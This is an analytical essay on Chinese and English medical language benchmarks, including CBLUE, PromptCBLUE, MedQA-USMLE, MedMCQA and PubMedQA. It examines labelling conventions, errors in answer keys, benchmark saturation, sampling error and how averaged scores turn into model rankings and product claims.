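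A search engine can use a query's intent to decide which kind of page to show first, and if the intent is wrong, the user usually has to search again. A clinic could use a similar classifier to send patients' messages to the right staff, where a mistake might delay urgent care. KUAKE-QIC would be a poor test for that use because none of its 11 intents marks an emergency, so even a model with a perfect score could have no way to flag a message about crushing chest pain.

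### CHIP-STS: do two patients' questions mean the same?

The pairs in CHIP-STS come from an online forum and concern diabetes, hypertension, hepatitis, AIDS and breast cancer. Five medical students labelled 30,000 of them under the guidance of a surgeon and a physician, with an agreement of 0.93. The diseases in the test set differ from those in the training set, so a model cannot succeed just by learning how people phrase questions about one disease. A good score is therefore more informative than it would be with a random split, though the questions still come from the same kind of source.

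Judging some pairs requires medical knowledge. Two questions about the harm of hepatitis B differ by a single Chinese character, which changes the blood markers from a pattern that usually indicates low infectivity to one that indicates high infectivity. The gold label is "different", and a model that relied on shared words would get it wrong.

Other labels do not follow from the literal meaning of the questions. One user asks whether sweat can spread hepatitis B, and another asks how hepatitis B spreads. The gold label is "same", but three of the first models answered "different". The models were right if the questions are read literally, because one is much narrower than the other. But the label makes sense for a website that reuses old answers, since a full explanation of how the virus spreads would also answer the question about sweat.

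Macro-F1 gives no extra weight to the error that would be more dangerous on such a website. If a model wrongly decides that two questions are the same, a patient may get advice meant for a different condition, whereas wrongly deciding that they differ only means that someone has to write a new answer.

### KUAKE-QQR and KUAKE-QTR: why GPT-4 scored so low

KUAKE-QQR compares two search queries, and KUAKE-QTR compares a query with a web page's title. In July 2023, Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on PromptCBLUE's versions of both tasks, with ten solved examples in each prompt. It scored 0.417 on QQR and 0.364 on QTR. Both tasks have four possible answers, so random guessing would score about 0.25. ChatGPT scored 0.304 and 0.231, so on QTR it did no better than guessing.

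These models are several generations old, and their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The scores are still worth explaining because any model tested this way could run into the same difficulty. GPT-4 may have misunderstood the queries, or it may have understood them but not known how the annotators used the labels.

The history of QQR's labels points to the second explanation. Zhang and colleagues describe the original labels as a scale on which 0 means "poorly related or unrelated", 1 "related" and 2 "strongly related". Zhu and colleagues judged this label set improper and asked CBLUE's organisers to re-annotate the task. PromptCBLUE's version has four labels, with these definitions:

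| Label | Meaning in PromptCBLUE |
|---|---|
| 2 | The queries mean the same |
| 1 | The second query is narrower |
| 0 | The second query is broader |
| -1 | The queries have no direct connection |

Some of the original labels make little sense on the original scale. One pair of queries is about which results are abnormal in leukaemia, first for a routine blood count and then for a blood test. Another is about whether people with diabetes can eat meat, and whether people with high blood sugar can. Both pairs are labelled 0, which marks them as unrelated. Under the later definitions, 0 would be correct for both, because "blood test" is broader than "routine blood count" and "high blood sugar" is broader than "diabetes". Perhaps the annotators were already recording which query was broader, and the published scale described their labels wrongly. But that does not explain why Zhang and colleagues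 also give the label 0 to a pair about why a small child snores and why a baby snores, since "baby" is narrower than "child".

The new labels did not remove the ambiguity either. In Zhu and colleagues' QQR example, one query is about which medicine makes a wound heal quickly, and the other is about which medicine to put on a wound. The second query is broader because it does not mention speed, but the gold label is "completely consistent", so a model that applied the stated definitions carefully would be marked wrong.

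QTR's grades are at least as hard to predict. A title about treating soft tissue injuries in the leg gets 2 out of 3 for a query about the thigh. A title about the effects, use and dosage of amino acids gets only 1 for a query about their use and dosage, although it covers both. One query about the cause of picky eating is paired with an identical title but labelled 0, which must be a mistake in either the data or the paper. Even after training, the three lay people in Zhang and colleagues' comparison matched the gold labels on only 62%, 71% and 75% of the items. The students who produced most of the gold labels had to match reference answers on only 85% of their check items.

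Outright labelling errors cannot explain GPT-4's scores, however. Medical annotators found an average error rate of 0.9% across 16 PromptCBLUE tasks after checking 5% of the samples, or 200, from each. Even if all of those errors had been in QQR, only about 14% of its labels would be wrong, and GPT-4 missed 58%. But labels that are correct under the guidelines can still be hard for an outsider to predict. A checker who knows the guidelines can accept "completely consistent" for the wound queries, while someone with only ten examples might reasonably choose "broader".

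Models that trained on many labelled pairs did far better. ALBERT-tiny, the weakest of CBLUE's first models overall, scored 0.80 on the original QQR, yet this small model is unlikely to have understood medical queries better than GPT-4. On PromptCBLUE's four matching tasks, one of which tests whether a page is relevant to a query, a fine-tuned model with 13 billion parameters averaged 0.78, compared with 0.52 for GPT-4. A competition later that year showed a similar gap between fine-tuning and few-shot prompting, with both groups using open models of 6 to 13 billion parameters. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Overview of the PromptCBLUE Shared Task in CHIP2023*, report that the best fine-tuning team averaged 71.4 out of 100 over 18 tasks, and the best prompting team averaged 40.3.

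Some of GPT-4's errors may still have come from weak understanding. It scored 0.728 on CHIP-STS, which has no confusing four-point scale. The only answers are "same" and "different", and guessing would score 0.50. Labels like the one on sweat and hepatitis may explain part of the shortfall. Zhu and colleagues analysed errors only for fine-tuned models and on other tasks, so they do not show whether GPT-4 was usually off by one grade or confused related queries with unrelated ones.

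The annotators' conventions seem to be the main cause of the low scores on QQR and QTR. A better test would give untrained people the same ten examples as the model. If they also scored around 0.4, we could infer little about the model's understanding from its score. Giving partial credit for neighbouring grades on QTR would also help, since accuracy counts a grade of 2 as just as wrong as a grade of 0 when the correct grade is 3.

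In a search engine, most errors of this kind do little harm, because a useful page appears only a little lower and the user can scroll down or search again. But learning the labels perfectly could make a search engine worse for some users. One QTR query asks how a drug used to kill the nerve of a decayed tooth affects an embryo. The title describes someone two months pregnant whose dentist had used such a drug, one containing arsenic. The gold label is 1, a poor match, so a search engine that followed it would rank this page low for a user who may be in the same situation.

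## Answering licensing-exam questions in MedQA-USMLE

Labelling conventions explain many of the errors on CBLUE, but they matter much less in MedQA-USMLE, where the model picks one of four options. Most items also require far more medical knowledge than deciding whether two search queries match. The meaning of a high score depends on how much of a doctor's work the model must do to answer the questions, and on whether the answer key is correct.

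### Where the questions came from

Jin and colleagues collected the US questions from publicly available real exams and mock tests, which they scraped from the exam-preparation websites Medbullets, AMBOSS and Lecturio. They do not report what share of the questions appeared in a real exam, and preparation sites generally write their own.

Later papers often do not make this distinction. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) lists the source as the US licensing exam itself, and *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes the items as questions "from USMLE medical licensing exams". *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (Saab, Tu and colleagues, 2024) uses the more accurate term "USMLE-style" in places. The difference matters for quality because the organisations behind the real exam try out new questions on candidates before counting them towards scores,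 while a question on a preparation site may not have been tested this way.

Jin and colleagues removed duplicate questions, then split the rest at random into training, development and test sets. To comply with US fair-use rules for copyrighted material, they also shuffled each question's options and deleted one wrong option at random, leaving four.

Deleting a wrong option from a five-option question raises the chance of a lucky guess from 20% to 25%. It can also make the question easier, depending on which option is removed. One question in the paper still has all five. A 57-year-old man has weakness on his right side, with a wasted forearm and a stiff leg, a combination typical of the motor neurone disease ALS. The solver must pick the factor associated with his condition, which is a mutation in the gene SOD1. The wrong options are a mutation in SMN1, two variants of immune-system genes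 and a viral infection. SMN1 is the tempting wrong option, because mutations in it cause a different motor neurone disease. Without that option, anyone who recognised the type of disease could guess the answer, whereas removing one of the immune variants would change little.

### One vignette, step by step

The question about the man with pain on urination, whose answer is *Chlamydia trachomatis*, shows what answering an item involves. Of the more than twenty facts in the vignette, three point towards the answer: the unprotected sex, the white blood cells in his urine and the culture that grew nothing. Several others, such as the absence of sores, protein and blood, help to rule out alternatives. His diabetes and his mother's rheumatoid arthritis are irrelevant.

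Answering the question requires knowing that chlamydia can infect the urethra without visible signs and does not grow in an ordinary urine culture because it lives inside human cells. Jin and colleagues quote a textbook passage that contains part of this knowledge, stating that at least a third of infected men have no evident signs of urethritis but generally have white blood cells in their urine.

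The model then has to infer that chlamydia fits this patient better than the other three options. Lupus can damage the kidneys, which would usually put protein or blood in the urine. Syphilis typically starts with a painless sore, and this man has pain and no sore. Tuberculosis can also produce white blood cells and a negative culture, but it usually develops over weeks or months, and his symptoms are three days old.

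Much of the clinical work is done before the question begins: someone has asked the man about sex and travel, got an honest answer, examined him and ordered the right urine tests. A doctor in an urgent care clinic starts with a patient who says it hurts to urinate, and has to think of each of these steps. The question also narrows the possible causes to four. Gonorrhoea can look very similar to the correct answer but is not an option, so the model never has to tell them apart. The doctor would normally test for both, arrange treatment and talk to the man about telling his girlfriend. A model can get the item right without being able to do any of this.

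### Case questions and single facts

Nearly all the US questions that Jin and colleagues sampled describe a patient and ask for a diagnosis, a treatment, a test or a mechanism. Only 2% ask for a single fact, such as a symptom of schizophrenia, compared with 69% of the questions sampled from Taiwan.

A case question can still come down to one remembered rule. In one question, a 67-year-old man who has smoked a pack a day since he was 20 visits a new doctor. He feels well apart from a mild cough and frequent urination. The solver must choose the test he needs now, and the answer is an abdominal ultrasound. Jin and colleagues explain this by his age and the lack of information about his abdomen, but a more likely reason is the US recommendation that men aged 65 to 75 who have ever smoked get one scan for a bulge in the main abdominal artery. Someone who knows that rule can ignore almost everything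 else in the vignette. His smoking would also justify a CT scan for lung cancer, but that is not an option, so the solver doesn't need to think of it.

Other questions require several steps. In one, a newborn whose mother has badly controlled diabetes becomes jittery, shakes its arms and legs, and then turns lethargic. The solver has to recognise low blood sugar and then explain it. The mother's extra sugar crossed the placenta, and the baby's pancreas responded by growing more insulin-producing cells. After birth, the mother's sugar no longer arrived, but the pancreas kept making too much insulin. The correct option is therefore "β-cell hyperplasia", an excess of those cells. Another tempting option, that the mother's insulin crossed the placenta, is wrong because insulin barely crosses it.

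Both questions count as cases, and each is worth one point. The total score therefore doesn't show how often a model reasoned through several steps rather than recalling a rule.

### What the real exam certifies

The real USMLE is a series of exams for doctors who want a licence to practise in the United States. Its candidates are mainly students and graduates of American MD programmes and of medical schools abroad. Step 1 tests the sciences behind medicine, and Step 2 Clinical Knowledge tests their use in patient care. Step 3, usually taken during the first years of hospital training, tests whether candidates are ready to treat patients without supervision. Candidates must pass the exams to get a licence, but state medical boards also require a medical degree and at least a year of supervised training.

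From 2004, candidates also had to pass Step 2 Clinical Skills, in which they interviewed and examined actors playing patients. The organisers suspended this exam in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and abolished it in January 2021. Medical schools and training programmes now assess those skills. Jin and colleagues say the licensing exams also test "fundamental patient-centered skills", but MedQA contains only multiple-choice questions.

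When a human candidate passes, the result adds to what teachers and supervisors have seen of that person at work, but a model that answers the same share of questions correctly has no such record.

A model that does well on MedQA hasn't formally passed the USMLE. Nananukul and Kejriwal compare their 14 models with a human passing score of 60%, and all of them exceed it. But MedQA is not an official version of the exam, and nobody has adjusted its difficulty to match one, so 60% on MedQA isn't necessarily a pass. Jin and colleagues gave no human score for comparison, explaining that human results vary too much because the best students get almost full marks while weaker ones fail.

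### MedMCQA and PubMedQA

Researchers often report scores on two other datasets alongside MedQA. The table compares them and gives the range of scores that Nananukul and Kejriwal found when they tested 14 models in September 2026.

| Dataset | Source | Task | Items scored | Lowest and highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA-USMLE | US exam-preparation websites | Choose one of four options, nearly always about a patient | 1,273 | 67.5% to 94.7% |
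| MedMCQA | Indian medical entrance exams and mock tests | Choose one of four options, usually about a single fact | 1,000 | 58.4% to 83.8% |
| PubMedQA | Abstracts of research papers | Answer a research question with yes, no or maybe | 500 | 74.8% to 81.6% |

MedMCQA contains about 194,000 questions in 21 subjects. Its organisers keep the answers to the official test set private and score it only through a leaderboard, so Nananukul and Kejriwal used a sample from the validation set. Scores have risen more slowly than on MedQA. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) reports 57.6% for Flan-PaLM, a large Google model, and 72.3% for its medical successor, Med-PaLM 2. Shorter questions are evidently no easier, since a model that hasn't learned the isolated fact being tested has to guess.

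PubMedQA is closer to a reading test and involves no patient. The model receives a study's abstract without its conclusion and has to judge what the results imply for the question in the title. *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (2026) lists a score of 78% for a single human annotator, so the best model is only about four points ahead of that annotator.

Better models also no longer seem to score much higher on PubMedQA. The strongest and weakest of the 14 models are less than seven points apart, compared with 27 points on MedQA. Warner and colleagues found that letting OpenAI's gpt-oss models reason for longer improved their results on almost every dataset, but not on PubMedQA. One possible reason is that the line between "yes" and "maybe" is a matter of judgement, in which case 82% may be close to the highest score anyone can reach.

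### From 36.7% to saturation

In 2020 the best system scored 36.7% on MedQA-USMLE. It combined a search of 18 medical textbooks with BioBERT, a language model trained on biomedical papers. A search engine alone, choosing the option that best matched the textbook passages, scored 36.1%, so the language model added only 0.6 percentage points.

Most of the difficulty was in finding the right passage. Medical experts judged that the textbooks contained enough information to answer 88 of 100 sampled questions. But when two doctors examined the 25 top-ranked passages, they found complete evidence for only 24 of 100 questions, partial evidence for 8 and none for 68. The search worked when a vignette had distinctive terms, such as a one-sided headache that gets worse with bright light, which leads to pages on migraine. It failed when the symptoms were common, and also when the question asked about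 treatment, because the system then had to work out the diagnosis before looking up a second passage.

Large language models can often skip this step because they have learned much of the relevant medicine from their training text. Saab and colleagues cite 2023 results of about 86.5% for Med-PaLM 2 and 90.2% for GPT-4 with an elaborate prompting method called Medprompt.

Med-Gemini, a version of Google's Gemini adapted to medicine, reached 91.1% on MedQA in 2024. Its developers had it write out its reasoning for MedQA's training questions, with and without web search. They then trained it further on the explanations that led to the right answer and repeated the cycle. This training added 3.2 points.

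On the test, Med-Gemini answered each question several times. The system then measured how much the answers disagreed, using a quantity called entropy:

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the share of answers that were a given option, and the sum runs over all options that were given at least once. H is 0 if all ten answers agree, 0.47 if they split nine to one, and 1 if they split evenly between two options. When H was above a set threshold, the model wrote web searches to settle the disagreement, read the results and answered again, for up to four rounds. Searching raised the score from 87.2% to 91.1%, so nearly four points came from an aid that exam candidates are not allowed to use. The searches could also have found some of the test questions, because the questions came from public sites.

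Scores have barely risen since then. *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* lists a result of 96% from 2024. In September 2026, the best models that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested, Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna, scored 94.7%. The lower score doesn't mean that models have become worse at medicine, because the researchers prompted them differently and did not test every leading model. But MedQA-USMLE scores don't reflect the two years of progress that is obvious elsewhere.

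Leading models now score so high on MedQA-USMLE that it no longer distinguishes between them, a state called saturation. Vals AI, a company that tests models, declared the benchmark saturated on its *MedQA* leaderboard and no longer runs it on new releases. The leaderboard's final ranking, from April 2026, has OpenAI's o1 in first place with 96.52%, ahead of the much newer GPT 5.4. The top ten models are within 0.64 points of one another, or about 13 questions out of 2,000. A score of 96% on 2,000 questions can vary by about 0.9 points either way by chance alone, so the order at the top means very little. Stanford AIMS's *MedHELM MedQA*, a database entry on a 1,000-question version of the test, also marks it as saturated.

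Vals AI's stated reason is that almost all recently released models score over 95%. However, only 13 of the 95 models on its own list do, and some that fall short, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 92.06%, were recent at the time. Whether the benchmark is saturated depends on which models are compared. A hospital that wants to keep patient data on its own computers may need a small model, and small models' scores still differ. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's test, only two of the six smaller models reached the level of human experts on MedQA.

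Scores from different testers are also hard to compare. Vals AI drew its 2,000 questions at random from MedQA, but the official test set has only 1,273. At least 727 of Vals AI's questions must therefore come from the training or development sets, which developers are free to train on.

The way a program reads the model's answer can affect the score even more. Vals AI lists Command R+ at 2.65%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, and notes that the model struggled to give answers in the required form. It lists Llama 4 Maverick at 43.3%, but all 14 models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's test, including Maverick, scored at least 67.5%. Warner and colleagues saw correct answers marked wrong because of their format, so they wrote a scoring program that also accepts an option's text in place of its letter.

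MedQA can still be useful for narrower purposes. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) uses it to compare two kinds of model on the same questions with the same scoring rule. The paper explicitly does not treat MedQA as a comprehensive measure of clinical reasoning.

### Errors in the answer key

As scores approach 100%, mistakes in the questions and answer key account for a growing share of the remaining errors. Saab and colleagues therefore had 18 primary care physicians in the United States re-examine the entire test set. At least three physicians judged each question independently. They each spent an average of just over four minutes per question.

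The physicians first saw the question and its four options without the answer key. They marked every option they considered appropriate and noted whether the question referred to something missing, such as a figure or a laboratory result. They then saw the key and could change their answer. A final answer that still did not include the keyed option counted as a vote that the key was wrong, and a final answer with more than one option counted as a vote that the question was ambiguous.

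To turn these votes into shares, the researchers drew a committee of three ratings for each question, with replacement, and repeated the draw 1,000 times. When they required a unanimous committee, the average results were:

| Problem | Share of test items | Approximate number out of 1,273 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 3.8% | 48 |
| Wrong key | 2.9% | 37 |
| More than one acceptable answer | 0.7% | 9 |

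Med-Gemini's score rose from 91.1% to 91.8% without the items that had missing information or wrong answer keys. When a majority of the committee was enough to remove an item, the score rose to 92.9%, but this rule discarded up to 20.9% of the questions.

The estimated share of wrong keys is uncertain and could be too low. The answers of any two physicians overlapped by about 50% on average before they saw the key and by about 75% afterwards, so many of them had evidently changed their minds. Some will have recognised a better answer than their own, but others may have deferred to the key, which would hide some of its errors.

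The figure could also be too high. The physicians worked in primary care but answered questions from many specialties, and the researchers did not instruct them to look anything up. Because the ratings for each committee were drawn with replacement, one physician's rating could fill all three places, so a few "unanimous" votes came from a single dissenter. The physicians agreed less about whether the answer key was wrong on questions that Med-Gemini had missed, which suggests that many of these questions were hard for people too.

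Warner and colleagues had one practising physician review samples from MedQA and other datasets. They give examples of faults but no error rates, so their review doesn't show how common the faults are. One MedQA question refers to a missing photograph of a woman's nails. Another asks for the next step in treating a man with chest pain and refers to a missing ECG, the recording of the heart's electrical activity. A third depends on a study summary that the dataset does not include.

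The physician judged all three impossible to answer, but this seems too strict for two of them. The man with chest pain has an irregular pulse of 136 and very low blood pressure, which together suggest a dangerous heart rhythm that needs an immediate electric shock, whatever the details of the ECG. In the study question, a treatment was associated with lower risk in one group of patients but not in another, and the question asks what explains the difference. A student of statistics would recognise this as effect modification without reading the summary. The question about the nails does seem to need its photograph.

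The faults in MedMCQA are cruder. One question is about which condition "Blockers" are indicated for, probably because the Greek letter in "β-blockers" got lost. Another is about the correct angle of a dental blade, but its only options are the letters A, B, C and D, with no angles. These items limit the MedMCQA score for reasons unrelated to medical knowledge.

The PubMedQA examples include "Do a critical analysis of secondary overtriage to a Level I trauma center?", which is not a question. It reads like output from the program that turned ordinary titles into questions for a large artificial part of the dataset. If the reviewed samples came from that part, we can learn little from them about the 500 human-labeled questions that researchers use for testing.

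### The score of a solver who is always right

Suppose that a share *e* of the keys is wrong, and that a solver always gives the medically correct answer. The solver gains the point on every item with a correct key and loses it on every item with a wrong one, so the score is

S = 1 − *e*

If 2.9% of the answer keys are wrong, as Saab and colleagues estimate, a solver that answers every question correctly would score 97.1%. A solver could score higher only by giving some wrong answers that happen to match wrong keys.

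Items with missing information lower the expected score further. If their share is *m*, and the solver still matches the key on a share *g* of them, the score becomes

S = 1 − *e* − *m*(1 − *g*)

If *m* is 3.8% and the solver guesses at random on the incomplete items, *g* is 0.25 and the score is about 94%. The best current results on MedQA are slightly higher. A solver who is always right could still reach them, because many incomplete items, like the one about the man with chest pain, can be answered from the text that remains. To score 96%, such a solver would have to match the key on about 71% of the incomplete items. None of the scores reported here exceeds 97.1%, the most such a solver could score, so the total alone does not prove that any model has learned wrong answers.

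However, the conclusion is sensitive to *e*. If physicians with more time and reference books found that 5% of the keys were wrong, the limit would fall to 95%. A model scoring 96.5% would then have to agree with at least 30% of the wrong keys.

Med-Gemini's results suggest that agreement of this kind does occur. It missed 8.9% of all questions. Excluding the roughly 6.7% with missing information or a wrong key, it missed 8.2%, which is about 7.7% of the original test. The excluded questions therefore account for only about 1.2 of the 8.9 points, so it matched the key on roughly four in five of them. Saab and colleagues also found that removing the questions with missing information made no significant difference, so Med-Gemini probably did about as well on those as on the others. If so, it matched the key on about two thirds of the questions where the physicians rejected the key, whereas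 a solver who was always right and agreed with the physicians would have matched it on none of them.

This is only a rough estimate, and it has several possible explanations. The physicians may have been wrong about some of those answer keys. The model's training text may have included the questions and their answers, which is known as contamination. The model had also trained on about 10,000 questions from the same websites, and could have learned which answers the question writers tend to prefer.

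Outdated teaching could have the same effect. Saab and colleagues mention that some answers in the key may be out of date, and more will become so as medical guidelines change, because the key is fixed as of 2020. A model that has learned mainly from older textbooks will match these outdated answers, while one that has learned the new guideline will lose the point for giving the answer a doctor should now give.

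## How task scores become rankings of medical models

CBLUE ranks models by the plain average of their eight task scores, which combines different measures: three scores are micro-F1, two are macro-F1 and three are accuracy. A model needs about 16 more correct answers to gain a point of accuracy on KUAKE-QQR, but it could gain a point of macro-F1 on CHIP-CTC by recognising two more nursing criteria, because macro-F1 counts rare categories such as nursing as much as common ones.

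### Equal weights in CBLUE

The table gives the scores of four of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2021.

| Task | RoBERTa-wwm-ext-large | BERT-base | RoBERTa-large | MacBERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMeEE | 61.8 | 62.1 | 62.1 | 62.4 |
| CMeIE | 55.9 | 54.0 | 54.4 | 51.6 |
| CHIP-CDN | 55.7 | 55.4 | 56.5 | 59.3 |
| CHIP-CTC | 69.0 | 69.2 | 70.9 | 68.6 |
| CHIP-STS | 85.2 | 83.0 | 84.7 | 85.6 |
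| KUAKE-QIC | 85.3 | 84.3 | 84.2 | 82.7 |
| KUAKE-QTR | 62.8 | 60.0 | 60.9 | 62.9 |
| KUAKE-QQR | 84.4 | 84.7 | 82.9 | 83.5 |
| Average | 70.0 | 69.1 | 69.6 | 69.6 |

RoBERTa-wwm-ext-large has the highest average of all 11 models. BERT-base averages almost a point less but scores higher than RoBERTa-wwm-ext-large on three tasks, CMeEE, CHIP-CTC and KUAKE-QQR. A weighted ranking would put BERT-base ahead only if each of these tasks had more than ten times the weight of each of the others, because its three leads add up to 0.8 points, while RoBERTa-wwm-ext-large's five leads add up to 8.2.

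RoBERTa-large and MacBERT-large have the same average score, so almost any change in the weights given to the tasks would rank one above the other. A company building a medical knowledge base would prefer RoBERTa-large, which is 2.8 points better at extracting relations, while a hospital coding diagnoses would prefer MacBERT-large, which is 2.8 points better at that task.

Equal weights also don't give the tasks equal influence on the ranking, because scores vary much more on some tasks than on others. If we leave out ALBERT-tiny, the weakest model, scores span 1.8 points on CMeEE and 21.8 on CHIP-CDN. ALBERT-xxlarge ranks tenth, below PCL-MedBERT, mainly because it scored just 37.5 on CHIP-CDN. Without that task, it would average 70.2 to PCL-MedBERT's 69.6 and rank eighth.

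The choice of tasks also weights the average. Three of CBLUE's eight tasks use material from the KUAKE search engine, so search queries account for 37.5% of the average. CHIP-CDN, the only task based on hospital records, accounts for 12.5%. These proportions reflect which datasets were available, and a hospital would be unlikely to choose them for its own purposes. Zhang and colleagues warn that choosing a model by its benchmark scores could cause real-world harm, though they attribute the risk to wrong labels in the data.

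### CBLUE's "human" score

The "Human" row in Zhang and colleagues' results averages 77.1, about seven points above the best model. The paper's detailed account of the experiment shows that this score comes from the majority vote of the three trained lay people, marked against the specialists' gold labels, although another passage attributes the human scores to "domain experts".

The paper's abstract calls this score the "human ceiling", but it isn't a ceiling even for these three people, because on every task at least one of them scored higher alone than the group did by voting. On CHIP-CDN, for example, one person scored 69 and the group scored 65. The best individual scores on each task average 79.4. The best model beat the lowest-scoring person on four tasks, including KUAKE-QQR, where the model scored 84.7 and the person scored 80.

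A model that averages 78 on CBLUE has outscored a committee of trained amateurs. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how well doctors do, so it is unknown whether the model has outscored them too. They could have found out by asking several specialists who had not written the gold labels to label the test items independently. Some specialists might well have scored below the amateurs, because the amateurs had practised the labelling conventions.

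### PromptCBLUE's average

PromptCBLUE, the version of CBLUE for large language models, covers a wider range of work. The 16 tasks in Zhu and colleagues' 2023 paper include most of the original ones, as well as tasks based on conversations between doctors and patients. In one, the model decides whether the patient actually has each symptom mentioned in the conversation. In others, it writes a report of the consultation or the doctor's next reply.

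To turn the datasets into prompts, three computer science graduate students each wrote about two instructions per task. Two medical experts and a language-processing researcher checked the instructions. ChatGPT then rephrased each one ten times, and the experts checked the results. The model being tested answers in ordinary text, and a program extracts the labels from its answers.

For the two writing tasks, the score is ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap. A program finds the longest series of words, or in Chinese usually characters, that occurs in the same order in the model's text and in the reference text. The series may have gaps. If it has length *L*, and the two texts have lengths *n* and *m*, the usual form of the score is

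ROUGE-L = 2*L*/(*n* + *m*)

This is also an F1 score, but it is based on shared characters instead of correct facts. In one consultation about a baby with a cough, the doctor diagnosed an upper respiratory tract infection, which takes eight characters in Chinese, including the word for "child". A fine-tuned Baichuan-13B wrote "childhood cold", which takes four. Three characters match, so the two phrases would score 2 × 3/12 = 0.50, although a cold is an upper respiratory tract infection. "Lower respiratory tract infection", a term that includes pneumonia, would have scored 0.88 because only one character would have been wrong.

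PromptCBLUE's overall score is the plain average of these ROUGE-L scores and the F1 scores for the other tasks. The table compares GPT-4, given a few solved examples in each prompt, with a 13-billion-parameter open model fine-tuned on the tasks.

| Type of task | Number of tasks | Metric | GPT-4, few-shot | Open model, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting facts and coding diagnoses | 5 | Strict micro-F1 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
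| Classifying text | 3 | Macro-F1 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| Matching texts | 4 | Micro-F1 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Judging symptoms in conversations | 2 | Strict micro-F1 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Writing reports and replies | 2 | ROUGE-L | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| All tasks | 16 | Average | 0.518 | 0.710 |

The overall lead of 19 points comes entirely from tasks with fixed labels. The two models were level on the writing tasks, which have no labelling scheme to learn. Those tasks were scored with ROUGE-L, which is too crude to show which model's writing was medically better.

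Baichuan-13B got the best overall score in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, but it overtook GPT-4, ChatGPT and the Chinese model ChatGLM only after training on thousands of examples for each task. When they fine-tuned it on only the 122 examples they had used in the prompts, it did worse than all three. PromptCBLUE's ranking therefore reflects both medical ability and knowledge of the labelling scheme, and it cannot separate the two.

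After fine-tuning, models with medical pre-training scored at most 0.005 higher than general models. ChatMed scored 0.688, against 0.683 for a general model of the same size, and Ziya-13B-medical scored 0.705, against 0.710 for the general Baichuan-13B.

The published averages also seem to contain a mistake. ChatGLM scored lower than ChatGPT on all 16 tasks, but its published overall score is higher, at 0.436 compared with 0.421. ChatGLM's task scores average 0.363. Anyone who read only the overall scores would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

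In the competition later in 2023, the best average scores were 71.38 with fine-tuning and 40.27 with prompting. Both groups used open models of similar size, so the gap came mainly from the fine-tuning. According to Zhu and colleagues' overview of the competition, the winning fine-tuning team used the original CBLUE datasets to enlarge its training data for nine tasks to 16,000 examples each. The best prompting team searched the training data for the solved examples most similar to each test item and added them to the prompt.

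A company that has thousands of labelled examples of its own task can reasonably compare models by their scores after fine-tuning. Because of the 31-point gap, those scores are of little use to a clinic that will use a model without fine-tuning it.

### Sampling error in MedQA scores

MedQA-USMLE needs no averaging over tasks, but its scores still depend on which questions happen to be in the test. Suppose its 1,273 questions are a random sample of all the questions of this kind that someone could write. For a model that answers 95% of them correctly, the 95% confidence interval is

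0.95 ± 1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05/1,273) = 0.95 ± 0.012

or 93.8% to 96.2%. If testers repeated the exercise with many new samples, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the model's accuracy on the whole pool. With 500 questions, the margin grows to 1.9 points. Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna, with their 94.7% on the full test, could each have an underlying accuracy anywhere from 93.5% to 95.9%.

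Overlapping intervals do not prove that two models are equally good, because both models answer the same questions. McNemar's test compares them using the questions that exactly one model gets right. Suppose one model leads by a percentage point, or 13 questions. If exactly one model is right on 33 questions, split 23 to 10, two equally good models would show a gap at least that large about 4% of the time. If exactly one is right on 63 questions, split 38 to 25, the figure is about 13%. Readers cannot run this test on leaderboards that publish only total scores.

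The newest scores are higher still, but they come from a smaller set of questions. TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models* reports that OpenEvidence, a US company that makes an AI search engine for doctors, tested its new model Darwin and three general models on 660 MedQA questions. Darwin answered all of them correctly. Claude Fable 5 scored 99.7% (two errors), Gemini 3.7 Flash 99.2% (five errors) and GPT-5.6 Sol 99.1% (six errors).

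The formula above breaks down at a perfect score and would give Darwin a margin of zero. An exact calculation puts the lower end of Darwin's interval at 99.4%. Because Darwin made no errors, every question that another model missed counts in Darwin's favour. Two equally good models that differed on six questions would split them six to none about 3% of the time. But OpenEvidence made three such comparisons, and the standard correction for this raises the figure to about 9%. Darwin's two-question lead over Claude Fable 5 is no better evidence than getting two heads in two coin tosses.

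Wrong answer keys make a perfect score harder to interpret. At the error rate that Saab and colleagues estimated, 660 questions would contain about 19 wrong keys. All four models must have given most of those wrong answers, unless these questions had fewer errors or the physicians in that study rejected too many keys.

### Rankings in announcements and product comparisons

OpenEvidence has used exam scores in its publicity for some time. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence AI scores 100% on USMLE* reported the company's claim that its AI had a perfect score on the licensing exam, up from 90% two years before. The company later presented Darwin as the first model with a perfect score on MedQA, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI*.

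When OpenEvidence announced Darwin, only partner institutions and researchers had access, so most doctors who read about its score could not use it. A different, faster model called Osler was to become the default for ordinary questions, with answers in under five seconds. OpenEvidence sensibly cautions that the benchmarks test models working alone, whereas doctors use such tools to support their own judgement.

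Public leaderboards differ in how much detail they show. Vals AI's MedQA ranking sorts models by a single accuracy figure. Sophont's *Medmarks v0.1, a new LLM benchmark suite of medical tasks* shows the scores of 46 models on each of 14 benchmarks, including MedQA and a test of medical calculations. A reader who cares mainly about calculations can compare the models on that test alone.

### OpenEvidence and UpToDate against general models

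OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, a similar tool from the publisher Wolters Kluwer, search medical literature or expert summaries and base their answers on what they find. This approach is called retrieval-augmented generation. Companies present it as safer than a general chatbot, but it can fail if the search retrieves the wrong passage or the model uses it badly.

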